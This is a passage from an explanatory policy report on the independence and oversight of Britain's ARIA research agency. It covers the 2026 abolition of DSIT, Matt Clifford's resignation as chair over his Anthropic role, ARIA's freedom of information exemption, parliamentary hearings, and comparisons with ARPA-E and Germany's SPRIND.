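*UK launches £15 million AI alignment project*, an article on the AI policy news site Transformer, welcomed the original £15 million but said it "pales in comparison" to Safeguarded AI's £59 million. By its count, Open Philanthropy, the field's largest philanthropic funder, had put around $12 million into technical research on alignment and oversight in the previous year. Open Philanthropy was also Transformer's main funder. On these figures, both British schemes were large for a small field.

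AISI spread £27 million over about 60 projects, so one bad choice costs it at most £1 million. ARIA spent its money on a single plan that Dalrymple had designed, and much of the theory it funded would be less useful if he was wrong about mathematical proofs. AISI's grants make it more likely that something will work, but ARIA had a better chance of producing results that fit together, so neither approach is obviously better.

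ARIA's annual report lists a "collaboration agreement" with the AI Security Institute (AISI) among the agency's achievements for July 2025, but gives no terms. It uses the institute's old name, which had been dropped five months earlier. The agreement may only have been the paperwork for joining the Alignment Project, since both date from the same month. AISI names ARIA among the fund's backers but doesn't say how much, if anything, each paid.

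There is no sign that a minister asked ARIA to join the project, which was led by a government unit. ARIA had been funding research on safe AI for a year by then, and a programme director could easily have wanted to support related work. A sceptic could still see ARIA's support as a small loss of independence, because ministers were promoting the fund and their officials would run it. If ARIA did contribute money, publishing the amount and who approved it would help to settle the matter.

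AISI tests AI models, and companies that make such models are helping to pay for its grants. The money goes to outside researchers rather than AISI's testers, which reduces the risk that a company could buy a more favourable assessment. But AISI might still hesitate to embarrass a donor if it hopes for another £5.6 million. Legal independence like ARIA's would not solve this problem either, since the Act restricts ministers, not companies.

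### The abolition of DSIT

On 15 July 2026, Parliament printed ARIA's annual report, in which the agency named DSIT as its sponsor and said it expected no changes to its role. The same day, Chi Onwurah, who now chairs the Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, sent Liz Kendall, the Secretary of State, a list of questions left over from a hearing on DSIT's work (Beyond the Vote's *Correspondence from Chair to Secretary of State for Science and Technology* (2026)). Five days later, Andy Burnham became prime minister, dismissed Kendall and abolished DSIT.

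The government and a Labour source gave reasons for scrapping DSIT that had nothing to do with ARIA. The government told Parliament that technology and innovation "are not separate sectors of our economy" and that DSIT's work would do more good in other ministries, according to Privacy Laws & Business' *DSIT scrapped and new AI minister appointed*. The Labour source had told the Financial Times, more bluntly, that there was a sense the department "has not been firing on all cylinders" (Electronic Specifier's *Andy Burnham scraps DSIT in department shakeup*).

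Burnham divided DSIT's work among three parts of government:

- Science and innovation went to the business department, which became the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade (BIST).
- Digital government, telecoms and online safety went to the culture department.
- AI strategy, the use of AI in public services, and AISI went to the Cabinet Office.

The UK government listed these moves in a fact sheet on 22 July. The fact sheet did not mention ARIA, which went to BIST with the rest of the science portfolio. Privacy Laws & Business reported that nobody yet knew which department would sponsor another arm's-length body, the Information Commissioner's Office, which regulates data protection.

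Patrick Vallance, the science minister and a former ARIA board member, also lost his job. Four days later he became chair of a new AI Taskforce, reporting directly to Burnham, according to the UK government's *AI to power change at the heart of government*. Kanishka Narayan, previously a junior minister at DSIT, became the first AI minister to attend Cabinet. He had already dealt with AISI in that earlier role, according to Akin Gump's *First Cabinet-Level UK AI Minister* (2026), so AISI kept a minister who knew it when it moved to a new department.

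| | ARIA | AISI |
|---|---|---|
| Legal form | Corporation with its own Act | Unit inside a department |
| Department before 20 July 2026 | DSIT | DSIT |
| Ministers before | Kendall and Vallance | Kendall and Narayan |
| Department afterwards | BIST | Cabinet Office |
| Minister afterwards | Jonathan Reynolds | Narayan, as AI minister |
| Who can change its research priorities | Its own staff and board, except on national security | Ministers |

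The Next Web's *Kanishka Narayan becomes the UK’s first cabinet-level AI minister* names Reynolds as head of BIST. According to the fact sheet, AISI moved to the Cabinet Office, but the government's announcement two days later said it moved to the Office for the Prime Minister and Cabinet, a new office that includes the core of the Cabinet Office. The AI Taskforce is also in the new office. Narayan leads the Taskforce and Vallance chairs it. Its staff report to Narayan and the country's top civil servant, and it works alongside Louise Haigh, the First Secretary of State. The announcement does not make clear whether AISI reports to the Taskforce or operates alongside it.

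That could matter, because the Taskforce exists to spread AI through public services and increase economic growth. If AISI found that a popular model was dangerous, it might have to tell officials who were trying to get hospitals to use the model. But those officials would also be the people who most needed to know.

Narayan also has a job in BIST, according to Dods Political Intelligence's *Kanishka Narayan*. Safeguarded AI therefore belongs to an agency in one department, while the government's AI strategy belongs to another, and one minister works in both. This arrangement may make it easier for ARIA to stay out of the government's AI plans, but harder to get the programme's results used.

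### Weeks of uncertainty

Burnham abolished DSIT before the details of its closure had been worked out. Two weeks later, on 4 August, Times Higher Education's *‘Vital issues’ being missed in post-closure DSIT limbo, say MPs* (2026) reported that ministers still had no published portfolios and that it was unclear where thousands of DSIT civil servants would work. A Labour Party account on LinkedIn had named Chris McDonald as the new science minister, but BIST repeatedly declined to confirm the appointment.

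Onwurah's committee wrote to three secretaries of state asking when they would finish the changes. She saw merit in spreading science and technology across government, but also a risk of "vital issues slipping down the agenda". She cited funding cuts at the Jodrell Bank observatory as a case where somebody needed to be accountable. Parliament was about to break until September, so her committee could not question the new ministers in public for several weeks.

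DSIT's officials, who had assessed ARIA's chair and paid its grant, mattered to the agency as much as ministers did. There is no sign that a payment arrived late, but if ARIA had needed approval for an unusual contract that August, it might have struggled to find out who could give it.

### Did the choice of department matter?

University leaders had warned about the merger before Burnham confirmed it. Adam Tickell, vice-chancellor of the University of Birmingham, expected universities and research to become "a small cog" in a large business department. Vivienne Stern of the representative body Universities UK feared "immense pressure to move more of the budget towards today's priorities". Hillman (2026), in *DSIT’s demise need not be a disaster*, quoted both sympathetically but thought they might prove too pessimistic.

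Stern's warning is the more serious one for ARIA. DSIT had an annual budget of about £14 billion and the business department about £4 billion, according to Times Higher Education's *Loss of DSIT opens door to ‘fundamental policy redesign’* (2026). BIST will probably spend more on research than on everything else, even after losing some of DSIT's money to other departments. Research will therefore be the most obvious place for a business secretary to find money for a struggling steelworks. Treasury rules make some such transfers difficult, and ARIA's £220 million is a relatively small sum, but its funding is easy to postpone because its projects may take ten years to produce results.

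Dunlop, at the Institute for Government, objected mainly to the waste. DSIT had struggled at first to influence other departments and had only just recovered from the disruption of being set up. She thought it made sense to keep AI, other new technologies and digital government together, and that Burnham should have given DSIT more support if he was unhappy with it. Narayan would now have to coordinate AI policy from two departments, neither of which ran the Government Digital Service, the team that modernises public services.

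Ben Johnson, who had advised several science ministers, told Times Higher Education that people would spend months moving desks, changing email addresses and working out their roles while AI advanced "at lightning speed". He thought Burnham intended a fresh start, so the government might scale back or scrap many of Vallance's policies.

Hillman, who runs the Higher Education Policy Institute and once advised a science minister, argued that the choice of department mattered less than whether the people in charge were competent and whether the prime minister and the Treasury listened to them. He thought science had done fairly well in the business department from 2009 to 2023, partly because a big department has more influence in Cabinet. Greg Clark, a former science minister, made a similar argument for putting research and business together, as did George Freeman, who had promised MPs in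 2021 that ARIA would be safe from meddling ministers. Freeman thought DSIT had paid too much attention to AI and not enough to other technologies.

Diana Beech, a former DSIT adviser, saw an advantage in a less sympathetic department. In DSIT, she argued, the scientific community had become "a little too comfortable making its case to people who already understood its value". Having to persuade less sympathetic officials may be healthy for science in general, but it is awkward for ARIA, which is supposed to fund research whose value most people do not yet understand.

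Hillman's argument is convincing up to a point. ARIA's budget had grown under a science minister who had sat on its board and a chair who had advised the prime minister. But if people matter most, ARIA had more to lose from Burnham's reshuffle than from its sponsor department's new name. Vallance left the science job on 20 July. Clifford resigned on 7 September after an MP raised concerns about his new job at Anthropic, as reported in Times Higher Education's *Matt Clifford resigns as Aria chair over Anthropic role* (2026). Within seven weeks, ARIA had lost its two best-connected supporters. Vallance still had influence with Burnham, but his new job was closer to AISI's work than to ARIA's.

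### ARIA by late 2026

The abolition of DSIT changed very little in ARIA's daily work. ARIA employs its own staff, and they did not have to move to another department as AISI's staff did. Reynolds could take over Kendall's powers without new legislation.

There was no known cut to ARIA's budget either. Before DSIT ceased to exist, it had allocated ARIA's grant for the year. BIST's Supplementary Estimate, due towards the end of the financial year, should provide the first good evidence of whether BIST kept ARIA's full allocation. It will show little about the much larger sums planned for later years. Burnham's government inherited those plans, and a new prime minister who wants a fresh start could revise them.

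ARIA's programmes also continued. Safeguarded AI's cybersecurity call had opened two months before the reshuffle, and by November ARIA was funding eight projects from it. There is no sign that ministers delayed the awards or influenced the choice of teams. However, the projects suited the government's interest in security, so they would have given ministers little reason to object.

The board had changed more. Strive Masiyiwa, a telecoms entrepreneur, had resigned in May, before the reshuffle, and Clifford's departure left a second empty seat. If nobody else has left or joined, the board has six non-executive members and four executives, so it still has the non-executive majority the Act requires. Reynolds can choose who fills both vacancies.

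There is no known announcement of a new chair or of a timetable for finding one. A long vacancy would cause practical problems, because under the Act the chair appoints the executive members of the board. ARIA said in its latest annual report that it was recruiting a permanent chief financial officer to replace an interim one who sat on the board. It would need an acting or new chair to appoint the permanent officer to the board.

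Reynolds has made no known public statement about ARIA's independence, and no new framework agreement has appeared to replace the one with DSIT. He may be content to leave ARIA alone, or he may not have had time to think about it. Either is good for ARIA for now, but it would be safer with a new agreement, because Reynolds never made the promises in the old one.

At a Lords hearing on 8 September, Fisher acknowledged that ARIA's position was weak. Unlike DARPA, she said, "Aria still has to prove its existence" (Times Higher Education's *Aria chief executive defends US investment partnerships* (2026)). She also said that there could be no agency like ARIA without one like UKRI to pay for basic research and long-term scientific infrastructure. Ministers have far more power over UKRI than over ARIA, so they could damage ARIA indirectly. If a university closed its mathematics department for lack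 of money, ARIA would have fewer people to fund, and the Act would not prevent that.

### What ARIA's law has added

By the end of 2026, AISI had survived the same political changes as ARIA without its own Act of Parliament, and it had more money to give researchers than when Labour renamed it. ARIA might therefore have survived without an Act too, at least under these governments.

But AISI had advantages that ARIA lacked. It could tell ministers what the newest AI models could do, which was immediately useful, and prime ministers could show it off abroad. ARIA had spent very little by the 2024 election and had few results. Without legal protection, it might have been an easy saving for a new government. The fact that AISI did not need an Act is therefore only moderate evidence that ARIA didn't either.

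The law seems to have mattered more for who chose the work. Both bodies have moved towards security, but it was a minister who announced AISI's change, in a speech. Dalrymple cancelled one plan at ARIA and Ammann wrote another, and both gave technical reasons that other researchers could dispute. Ministers could not have ordered Safeguarded AI to keep its original goal.

UKRI is a third case, in which Labour ministers did want to influence spending. In the House of Lords Science and Technology Committee's *Corrected oral evidence* (2026), Vallance said that UKRI would spend £14.5 billion on research that scientists proposed out of curiosity, £8.3 billion on the priorities of government and society, and £7.4 billion on support for companies. The second and third categories would favour subjects in the government's industrial strategy, though experts would still choose individual projects.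 Lord Drayson asked whether ministers were taking more control. Vallance said that governments had always needed some research for their own purposes and that the new system only made the division clearer.

Ministers are not known to have tried to divide ARIA's budget in this way. The Act would have made this difficult, and they also had less reason to try. The £15.7 billion in UKRI's second and third pots is almost thirteen times ARIA's entire settlement to 2030, so steering ARIA as well would have added little.

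Being close to ministers has also given AISI advantages that ARIA's independence cannot provide. By early 2026 AISI's chief technology officer, Jade Leung, was also the prime minister's AI adviser. Australia's AI Safety Institute joined the Alignment Project, and in May 2026 British and Australian ministers met in Canberra as their institutes agreed to share information about the most advanced AI (UK government's *UK and Australia pact on fast moving AI security risks*). A government institute can negotiate with other governments more easily than a research funder can. ARIA can choose its own partners, but it can offer a minister's authority in talks only if a minister agrees to take part.

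ARIA also had such connections while Clifford was its chair. But unlike AISI's leaders, ARIA's could choose how close to get to ministers. That is an advantage, though an agency that needs a new budget every few years may not feel free to keep its distance.

This evidence comes from two organisations, both only a few years old. The governments of Sunak, Starmer and Burnham each supported AI safety research to some extent, and no minister is known to have tried to stop a project at either body. A minister who wanted AISI to drop research on AI that escapes human control could tell its director to do so. At ARIA, the same minister would have to persuade a programme director, find a national security reason, attach a condition to the funding, or appoint a new chair (Reynolds already has one to appoint) and wait for the agency's priorities to change.

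## The chair's job at Anthropic and Parliament's scrutiny of ARIA

Reynolds must appoint a new ARIA chair because Matt Clifford took a job at Anthropic, the American AI company that makes Claude. Officials had agreed that he could do both jobs, but five days after the arrangement became public, he announced he would step down from ARIA.

### From the job offer to the resignation

Officials learned of Clifford's plans on 31 July 2026, eleven days after Burnham had abolished DSIT. The science minister, Chris McDonald (2026), later told Onwurah that officials had followed the code of conduct for board members of public bodies and had settled on two main conditions in August. Clifford would recuse himself from decisions that could benefit Anthropic, and safeguards would stop the company from exploiting what he learned at ARIA. The interim permanent secretary of the new business department agreed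 to this, but McDonald did not say whether a minister had.

Clifford's first term as chair ended that same month, so he could have left without resigning. He stayed on for a second.

His new job became public on 2 September. The Stack reported that he would be Anthropic's managing director of international affairs, leading its work with governments outside North America as part of a policy team of 70. Those include the British government. The job was full-time, according to Chemistry World's *Aria chair steps aside after conflict of interest concerns*.

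Two days later Onwurah wrote to Narayan, the AI minister. In her letter, the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), she called the post "a global lobbying role" and said that holding it while remaining ARIA's chair created "a clear conflict of interest". She asked Narayan to answer four questions about it by 18 September.

On 6 September Clifford decided to resign, and he announced it the next day, saying he did not want his new role to distract from ARIA's work. The Guardian reported that senior MPs had forced him out. The Next Web's *Matt Clifford quits as ARIA chair over his Anthropic job* described the facts as consistent with both accounts. Times Higher Education reported that Reynolds asked him to stay until 6 November to give the government time to find a replacement.

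McDonald, whose department sponsors ARIA, replied on the day of Onwurah's deadline. The table compares her questions with his answers, which mostly concern the two months Clifford had left as chair.

| Onwurah's question | McDonald's answer |
|---|---|
| What safeguards give people confidence in ARIA's independence? | Clifford must stay out of discussions and decisions that could give Anthropic a disproportionate benefit. ARIA must not agree any partnership with Anthropic before he leaves, and must report to the department every fortnight. |
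| What assessment did the government make before it let him keep both jobs? | Officials assessed actual and perceived conflicts under the code of conduct. He did not give their reasoning. |
| What stops commercially valuable information from reaching Anthropic? | Clifford must not use ARIA's information to Anthropic's advantage, and ARIA must not share sensitive information inappropriately. |
| When is a conflict too serious for recusal? | No direct answer. |

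The last question matters most for the next chair, because without an answer, a candidate who works for an AI company cannot tell whether the job is open to them. McDonald did ask his officials to look for ways to strengthen the new department's handling of conflicts of interest. He also wrote that the department would begin arrangements to appoint a successor. By early December there was no known announcement of a new or interim chair.

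### What a chair could do for an AI company

As ARIA's chair, Clifford could not have awarded Anthropic a grant, because the board leaves individual programmes, including the choice of which teams to fund, to the executives.

But ARIA is an Anthropic customer, with a commercial licence like those it has with other AI providers, according to The Next Web. Anthropic said that Clifford had no part in ARIA's commercial discussions with it and could not see them, because ARIA's executives handled them with outside lawyers. That is a sensible precaution, but an executive deciding whether to renew the licence would still have an incentive to please a chair who worked for the supplier. Under the Act, the chair appoints ARIA's executive members and sets their pay, with the minister's consent.

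Information is harder to control than decisions. One ARIA programme aims to cut the cost of AI hardware to a thousandth of its present level. In August 2026 Anthropic signed a $45 billion computing deal with Nscale, a British company. If ARIA's board heard, months before publication, that one of its teams had found a way to make AI hardware far cheaper, that information would be valuable to a company about to commit billions of dollars to existing hardware. Clifford could keep the secret and still let it affect his advice to his Anthropic colleagues about such a deal, perhaps without noticing. ARIA's fortnightly reports could record that he had left a meeting, but not that his advice had been affected.

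Safeguarded AI presents a different problem because its tools will be free for everyone. Dalrymple hoped that AI companies would use them to train their models. A toolkit that helped all AI companies equally would not give Anthropic a "disproportionate" benefit, so Clifford could arguably have joined a discussion about the programme without breaking McDonald's rules. Yet each company would prefer tools that suited its own models, and all would save money if taxpayers funded research they needed. Each cybersecurity team can also spend up to about £1.4 million on computing, and some of that may go to Anthropic.

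An agency that funds safety research must be free to criticise the companies whose products it studies. In 2024 Dalrymple argued that testing alone, which the main AI companies relied on, could not guarantee that a model was safe. If a company complained about a programme director who said such things, the director would need the chair's support, and a chair employed by that company would be badly placed to give it.

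### Whether recusal was enough

ARIA's *Conflicts of Interest Policy* (2024) covers perceived conflicts as well as real ones, and defines a perceived conflict as one that an outsider could reasonably believe exists. Clifford's two jobs clearly met that definition, whether or not he ever favoured Anthropic. Anyone working with ARIA must declare a conflict as soon as it seems likely. ARIA then tries to agree a plan with the person, which might include having a colleague without a conflict shadow their decisions to check that they follow due process. If they can't agree, ARIA settles the plan after consulting the chief executive or a non-executive board member.

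Those rules work well for a programme director but less well for a chair, who appoints the chief executive. It made sense for the department to handle Clifford's case. Fisher told the House of Lords Science and Technology Committee on 8 September that ARIA "did not have a role in that decision", according to Times Higher Education. She said she understood the concern and thought it essential that ARIA's chair have no conflict of interest that impedes the agency.

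ARIA's *Register of Board, Committee Member + Programme Directors Interests* (2023) listed Clifford's directorship of Entrepreneur First, a company he co-founded to support start-ups, and his government work on AI. Board members also had to declare their personal shareholdings and their relatives' interests to ARIA, but ARIA did not publish these. The register therefore showed that the chair was an investor, but not whether he personally owned shares in an AI company.

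There was a reasonable case for letting Clifford stay. ARIA wants board members who understand AI, and many of the best candidates work in the industry. It already had a non-executive from Isomorphic Labs. Mathematics for Safe AI accounted for only 11% of ARIA's research spending in 2025–26, so a chair who avoided the subject would still have had plenty to do. ARIA would also have kept the relationships that had helped it win its budget. Nobody has alleged that Clifford did anything improper.

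However, the 11% figure understates how much of ARIA's work involves AI. In the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Oral evidence* (2025), Gur said he saw "enormous opportunity" for ARIA to lead in using AI to direct research. One programme director had already tried out her ideas on 20 or 30 AI agents acting as scientists. A chair who could not discuss which AI companies might benefit from such plans would miss some of the agency's most important strategic decisions. The chair's absence would also do more harm than an ordinary board member leaving for an hour, because the chair is supposed to run the meeting.

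Clifford's relationships with ministers also became a difficulty once he represented two employers. ARIA's chair lobbies ministers for money, and Anthropic had hired him to deal with governments. When he called a minister about AI, the minister could not be sure which job he was doing, and Clifford might not have been able to separate them himself. Recusal was probably adequate for a two-month handover in which ARIA could make no deals with Anthropic, but it was a poor arrangement for a second term that would have lasted until 2030.

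### Independent of ministers but open to industry

Ministers cannot choose ARIA's research projects, but the Act does not stop its chair from working for one of its suppliers. Parliament gave ministers the power to make rules on conflicts of interest at ARIA, but they are not known to have used it. Protecting ARIA from industry influence therefore depended on a code of conduct, Clifford's honesty and the judgement of officials whose department was less than two weeks old when they learned of the problem.

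Ministers and their officials also held all the formal power over the outcome. The department cleared the arrangement. Reynolds, who could have dismissed Clifford at any point, asked him to stay for two more months and will choose his successor. Onwurah's committee could only ask questions and publish the answers, but two days after she wrote, Clifford decided to leave.

The department had agreed to keep Clifford, so his departure is not evidence that ministers wanted to punish ARIA or change its research. But it lets Burnham's government choose a new chair, which it had not expected to do until 2030. Reynolds could pick somebody with no ties to ministers or AI companies, which would make ARIA more independent than it was under Clifford. But that person might be much worse at persuading the Treasury to pay ARIA £400 million in 2029–30.

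### The freedom of information exemption

British freedom of information law lets anyone request information held by a public body, including unpublished emails and minutes, but ARIA is exempt. In December 2021 Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat, proposed an amendment to end the exemption. Baroness Chapman, speaking for Labour's front bench, supported him. She called the government's determination to keep ARIA's projects and decisions secret "worrying" and asked whether ministers believed in transparency.

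Clement-Jones put her question to the Labour government in July 2025 (Hansard, 2025). Vallance, by then the science minister, replied that the government had no plans to end the exemption. He said ARIA was a small body with few administrators and should spend most of its effort on research. He added that the founders of ARPA had thought other countries failed to copy it because they kept everything "on too short a leash". Clement-Jones said this sounded "dangerously like" the argument Lord Callanan, a Conservative minister, had made in 2021.

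Vallance gave one useful figure, which was that ARIA had spent 300 hours over the previous few months answering requests under a separate set of rules on environmental information, or about eight weeks' work for one person. That is a nuisance for a small agency, but ARIA spent £23.7 million on running costs in 2025–26 and could afford to hire somebody to deal with requests. Parish councils with a single part-time clerk have to comply with the Freedom of Information Act.

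Lord Watts, a Labour peer, raised a newer worry that one person could use AI to generate 100,000 questions in about half an hour. That would be a problem for every public body, so it is a better argument for changing the law for all of them than for exempting ARIA. The law also already lets public bodies refuse vexatious requests.

When Clement-Jones brought up DARPA, which has to comply with the American law, Vallance answered that it was much larger, with close to 1,000 people across the ARPA family of agencies. The difference in size is real, but it suggests that the exemption should end once ARIA has grown, and nobody has proposed a size at which it would.

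According to Vallance, ARIA discloses who receives programme funding, what it spends on its operations and how its money is spread across the regions. Gur told the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee that the agency's exemption from freedom of information law was "not a mandate to operate in secret". Lord Patel, a crossbench peer, agreed that ARIA had been transparent without being subject to that law.

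The weakness of voluntary publication is that ARIA decides what to include. It has published the theory behind Safeguarded AI in great detail, but no clear account of which teams shared the extra £18 million for tooling. If freedom of information law covered ARIA, a researcher could ask for the figures and appeal to a regulator against a refusal.

Two other routes are partly open. ARIA's sponsor department is not exempt, so somebody could ask it for the conflict assessment that McDonald described, although officials might find legal grounds to withhold parts of it. The Environmental Information Regulations, which give people a right to information about air, water, emissions and similar matters, also still apply to ARIA. The July 2025 exchange began with a request about one of its climate research areas. The result is rather arbitrary, because a campaigner has a legal right to ask ARIA about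 its research on cooling the planet but not about most of its AI work.

The National Audit Office, which audits public bodies for Parliament, examines ARIA's accounts every year, and the Act requires ARIA to present them to Parliament along with an annual report. The audit can establish that the figures are right and that ARIA spent the money on things Parliament had authorised, but not whether spending £5.4 million on mathematical theory was a good idea.

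### What members of Parliament asked

Much of the public questioning of ARIA's leaders has taken place at three hearings, in the Lords in November 2024, the Commons in September 2025 and the Lords again in September 2026.

At the first hearing, Baroness Willis, a professor of biodiversity, asked the House of Lords Science and Technology Committee's witnesses who "kicks the tyres" on a new research area. She had noticed that ARIA's plant programme seemed close to work on rice that the Gates Foundation had already funded extensively. Gur replied that ARIA's internal review looked hard for such overlaps, and that this programme had the much bolder aim of building a new working part inside a plant cell. Willis said the programme was outside her specialism, but as a plant scientist by background she knew enough to name a possible overlap. Nobody at that hearing asked a similar question about the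 mathematics in Safeguarded AI.

MPs struggled to get ARIA to name a failure. When Adam Thompson, a Labour MP, asked for examples in 2025, Gur said that the only real failure would be to notice a problem and not act. He then said that he had been so anxious to keep ARIA out of politics that it had at first barely talked to the regulators of brain technology, which he now thought was a mistake. Clifford expected to have more to report at the next hearing about stopping weak projects. By the time that hearing took place, Gur had left, and Clifford had resigned the day before.

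Onwurah asked how ARIA's discoveries would influence industrial policy, and whether ARIA would email the business secretary or expect "Jonny Reynolds" to read its reports. Clifford said that ARIA usually reached other departments through DSIT. Ten months later, DSIT no longer existed and Reynolds was ARIA's sponsor. That should make it easier for him to hear about promising research and for his officials to suggest what ARIA should look for.

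### American partners and the regions

Lord Drayson used both Lords hearings to ask whether Britain would benefit from what ARIA paid for. In 2024 he asked who would own the results of work ARIA was funding at Cornell University in New York, and Gur said Cornell would. ARIA leaves intellectual property with the institutions it funds, wherever they are, but if they license it to an organisation outside the UK, Britain receives an extra royalty. Gur thought ARIA should fund foreign teams if their skills made a programme ten or a hundred times more likely to succeed, or increased its effects by as much.

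By 2026 Drayson was more concerned about "activation partners", the organisations ARIA works with to turn research into companies and products. He asked Fisher why most of them were American. She said ARIA had chosen investors who knew how to build world-class companies, on condition that they set up operations in the UK and invested all the money there. A start-up's survival mattered more to her than its investors' nationality. Drayson feared that the partners would become "acquisition partners", helping foreign investors buy the best of ARIA's intellectual property. According to Times Higher Education, Fisher replied, "I don't see that as a huge risk." She also thought ARIA could not be solely responsible for making companies want to stay in Britain.

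ARIA's conditions partly address the objection. They bring experienced investors to Britain, and Vallance had told the Lords in 2025 that seven global companies had opened British subsidiaries. But a requirement to invest in the UK does not prevent a successful company from moving abroad or selling itself to an American company a few years later. Gur described the royalty as covering licences, but did not say what would happen if a foreign buyer took over the whole company.

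Clifford argued in 2024 that adoption matters more than ownership, based on an estimate that innovators capture only about 2% of the value they create. But if so, Britain would also gain from using inventions that other countries had paid for, so ARIA must show that its programmes produce things that nobody else would have funded.

Drayson's worry applies least to Safeguarded AI, because the programme gives its main tools away. American AI companies may be among the biggest users, and neither a royalty nor a British office would change that. How much Britain benefits will depend on whether its own hospitals, power companies and software firms also use the tools.

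Fisher conceded more about the regions, admitting that "we are not where we want to be". ARIA's funding is heavily concentrated in Oxford, London and Cambridge. Her remedy was new hiring processes. These could help if they bring in directors from elsewhere who know good researchers whom the present ones overlook, but the effect would be slow. Ministers could press for faster change by attaching a regional condition to ARIA's grant, but that would break their promise not to steer its money.

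### Scrutiny, secrecy and risk

ARIA's leaders have good reason to worry that close scrutiny would make them cautious. Clifford told the Lords in 2024 that an organisation like his would always be tempted to look for "quick wins" to keep its supporters happy. An official who expects to defend every failed project to MPs may avoid risky ones.

The hearings provide little support for this fear. Members repeatedly said they wanted ARIA to take risks, and Kit Malthouse suggested calling its failures "discoveries". ARIA's research on cooling the climate continued despite having its own oversight committee and being subject to environmental information requests. Members mostly pressed ARIA on British ownership, the regions and economic growth. If scrutiny distorts ARIA's choices, it may do so by making projects with visible local benefits more attractive than mathematical work on AI safety, which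 has few such benefits.

Clifford's resignation gives only limited support to the opposite claim, that secrecy erodes the public support ARIA needs to stay independent. Officials had considered his case for weeks, but when the news broke, outsiders knew only that the department had approved it and that he would stay out of some decisions. An explanation published the same day might have won him a more sympathetic hearing, but it probably would not have prevented his resignation, because Onwurah objected to the conflict itself. The secrecy also did not result from ARIA's exemption from freedom of information law, since the department that made the assessment is covered by that law and could have published it voluntarily.

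If reviewers expected a newspaper to print their comments on a strange proposal, they might be less frank, and a programme director might avoid the proposal altogether. Publishing the final awards, the reasons for closing a project or the conditions placed on a board member with a conflict of interest would do far less damage, because those decisions would already have been made. The Freedom of Information Act has exemptions for commercial secrets and frank advice, so Parliament could apply it to ARIA without exposing every discussion. ARIA could publish its board members' shareholdings in AI companies, and the plans for managing their conflicts, without waiting for a change in the law.

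## How other agencies with legal independence have fared

Other independent bodies have faced harder political tests than ARIA has so far. An American president repeatedly proposed closing ARPA-E, the energy research agency where Gur once worked. Germany's agency for breakthrough inventions, SPRIND, struggled with ordinary budget rules for its first four years. The British government is abolishing NHS England, which runs the health service in England day to day, even though Parliament gave it legal independence.

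### ARPA-E and the White House

Congress established ARPA-E in 2007 to fund energy research that is too early or too risky for private investors, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense's *Congress cuts Dept of Energy dollars, shifts IIJA funding*. The agency follows the DARPA model, with programmes that last about three years. It is formally less independent than ARIA, because it is part of the Department of Energy and the president nominates its director.

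In his first budget, in 2017, Donald Trump asked Congress to close ARPA-E by mid-2019, cancel more than $46 million that the agency had not yet committed, and set aside another $45 million to pay for the closure. Congress had not agreed to any of this when the Department of Energy told ARPA-E to withhold the full $91 million. Eddie Bernice Johnson, the senior Democrat on the House science committee, asked the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive for Congress, to look into ARPA-E's funding (House Science Committee Democrats' *GAO Finds Trump Administration Illegally withheld ARPA-E Funds* (2017)).

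In *Impoundment of the Advanced Research Projects Agency-Energy Appropriation Resulting from Legislative Proposals* (2017), GAO found that ARPA-E had broken the Impoundment Control Act by withholding funds that Congress had approved. A president must send Congress a special message before holding back such funds, and Trump had not sent one. By the time GAO issued its decision on 12 December, ARPA-E could spend the money again.

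The law gave less protection against delay. From May to September 2017 the department reviewed ARPA-E's calls for proposals, and the agency could not make new awards under a call until officials had finished reviewing it. They approved nearly all of the funding, and GAO decided that nobody had been required to report the delay to Congress. A delay of several months still harms an agency that is supposed to move quickly, even if all the money eventually arrives.

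Trump proposed closing ARPA-E again in later budgets, but Congress kept funding it, and by the 2025 financial year the agency had $460 million. Congress could do this because it writes the spending bills, and the president's budget is only a request. Trump's own party controlled both houses in 2017 and 2018, so partisan opposition alone does not explain the agency's survival.

ARPA-E also had supporters who could point to results. AAU (2026), the association of leading American research universities, counts 36 ARPA-E-backed companies that investors have bought or floated on the stock market, for a total of over $22.3 billion, and more than 8,800 scientific articles. These figures do not show what would have happened without ARPA-E, and the universities that quote them receive its grants. But a member of Congress can defend a geothermal company or a battery manufacturer much more easily than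 the principle of high-risk research.

In 2025 Trump's second administration asked for a 57% cut to ARPA-E's budget instead of closure. The Department of Energy's *FY 2026 Congressional Justification* (2025), which set out the request, nevertheless stated that ARPA-E had "demonstrated the efficacy of its model". In the Energy Sciences Coalition's *Statement in Support of ARPA-E* (2025), universities, companies and laboratories asked for an increase to $500 million. A subcommittee of the Republican-led House proposed $350 million (Hill Heat's *Markup of FY26 Energy and Water Development and Related Agencies Bill* (2025)), and Congress settled on that amount. ARPA-E's budget therefore fell by $110 million, a little over 40% of the cut the White House had requested.

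The administration then asked for $200 million for ARPA-E for 2027. The Department of Energy's *FY 2027 Congressional Justification* shows running costs staying at $40 million while project funding falls from $310 million to $160 million. The agency would keep its offices and staff but fund about half as much research.

The same document describes ARPA-E's research as supporting "the administration's goal of restoring U.S. energy dominance", much as ARIA described its own work as helping Labour's mission for growth. There is some evidence that the alignment goes beyond wording. ARPA-E put $135 million into fusion power in 2026, while the administration had requested no money for wind, solar and hydrogen research in the department's 2026 budget. But ARPA-E was evidently not just copying the president's priorities. Fusion is a natural subject for such an agency, and the American Nuclear Society's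 *ARPA-E commits $135 million for fusion commercialization* points out that the White House was also trying to cut $50 million from another fusion budget.

Congress's protection has also become less reliable. GAO's *Application of the Impoundment Control Act to Renew America's Schools Program Appropriations* (2025) found that the Department of Energy had broken the same law again, this time by delaying money for schools. The Federation of American Scientists' *One Year into the Trump Administration* reports that the department also departed from Congress's detailed guidance on how to divide its 2025 money among offices working on renewable energy and efficiency, and that agencies had always followed such guidance before. ARPA-E is safer than those offices because Congress funds it under a separate heading, but that helps only if the department spends what Congress has approved.

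### SPRIND and Germany's budget rules

The German government founded SPRIND in Leipzig in December 2019 as a limited company, with the state as its only shareholder. Politicians generally wanted it to succeed, but it was restricted in how it could invest. In written evidence to the Bundestag, the German parliament, in 2023, its director, Rafael Laguna, quoted the research minister, Bettina Stark-Watzinger, who had said that nobody can leap or sprint with lead on their feet. He explained that if an early test of an invention went well, SPRIND could not invest directly in the inventor's company. It had to create a wholly owned subsidiary and ask the ministries to lend the subsidiary money.

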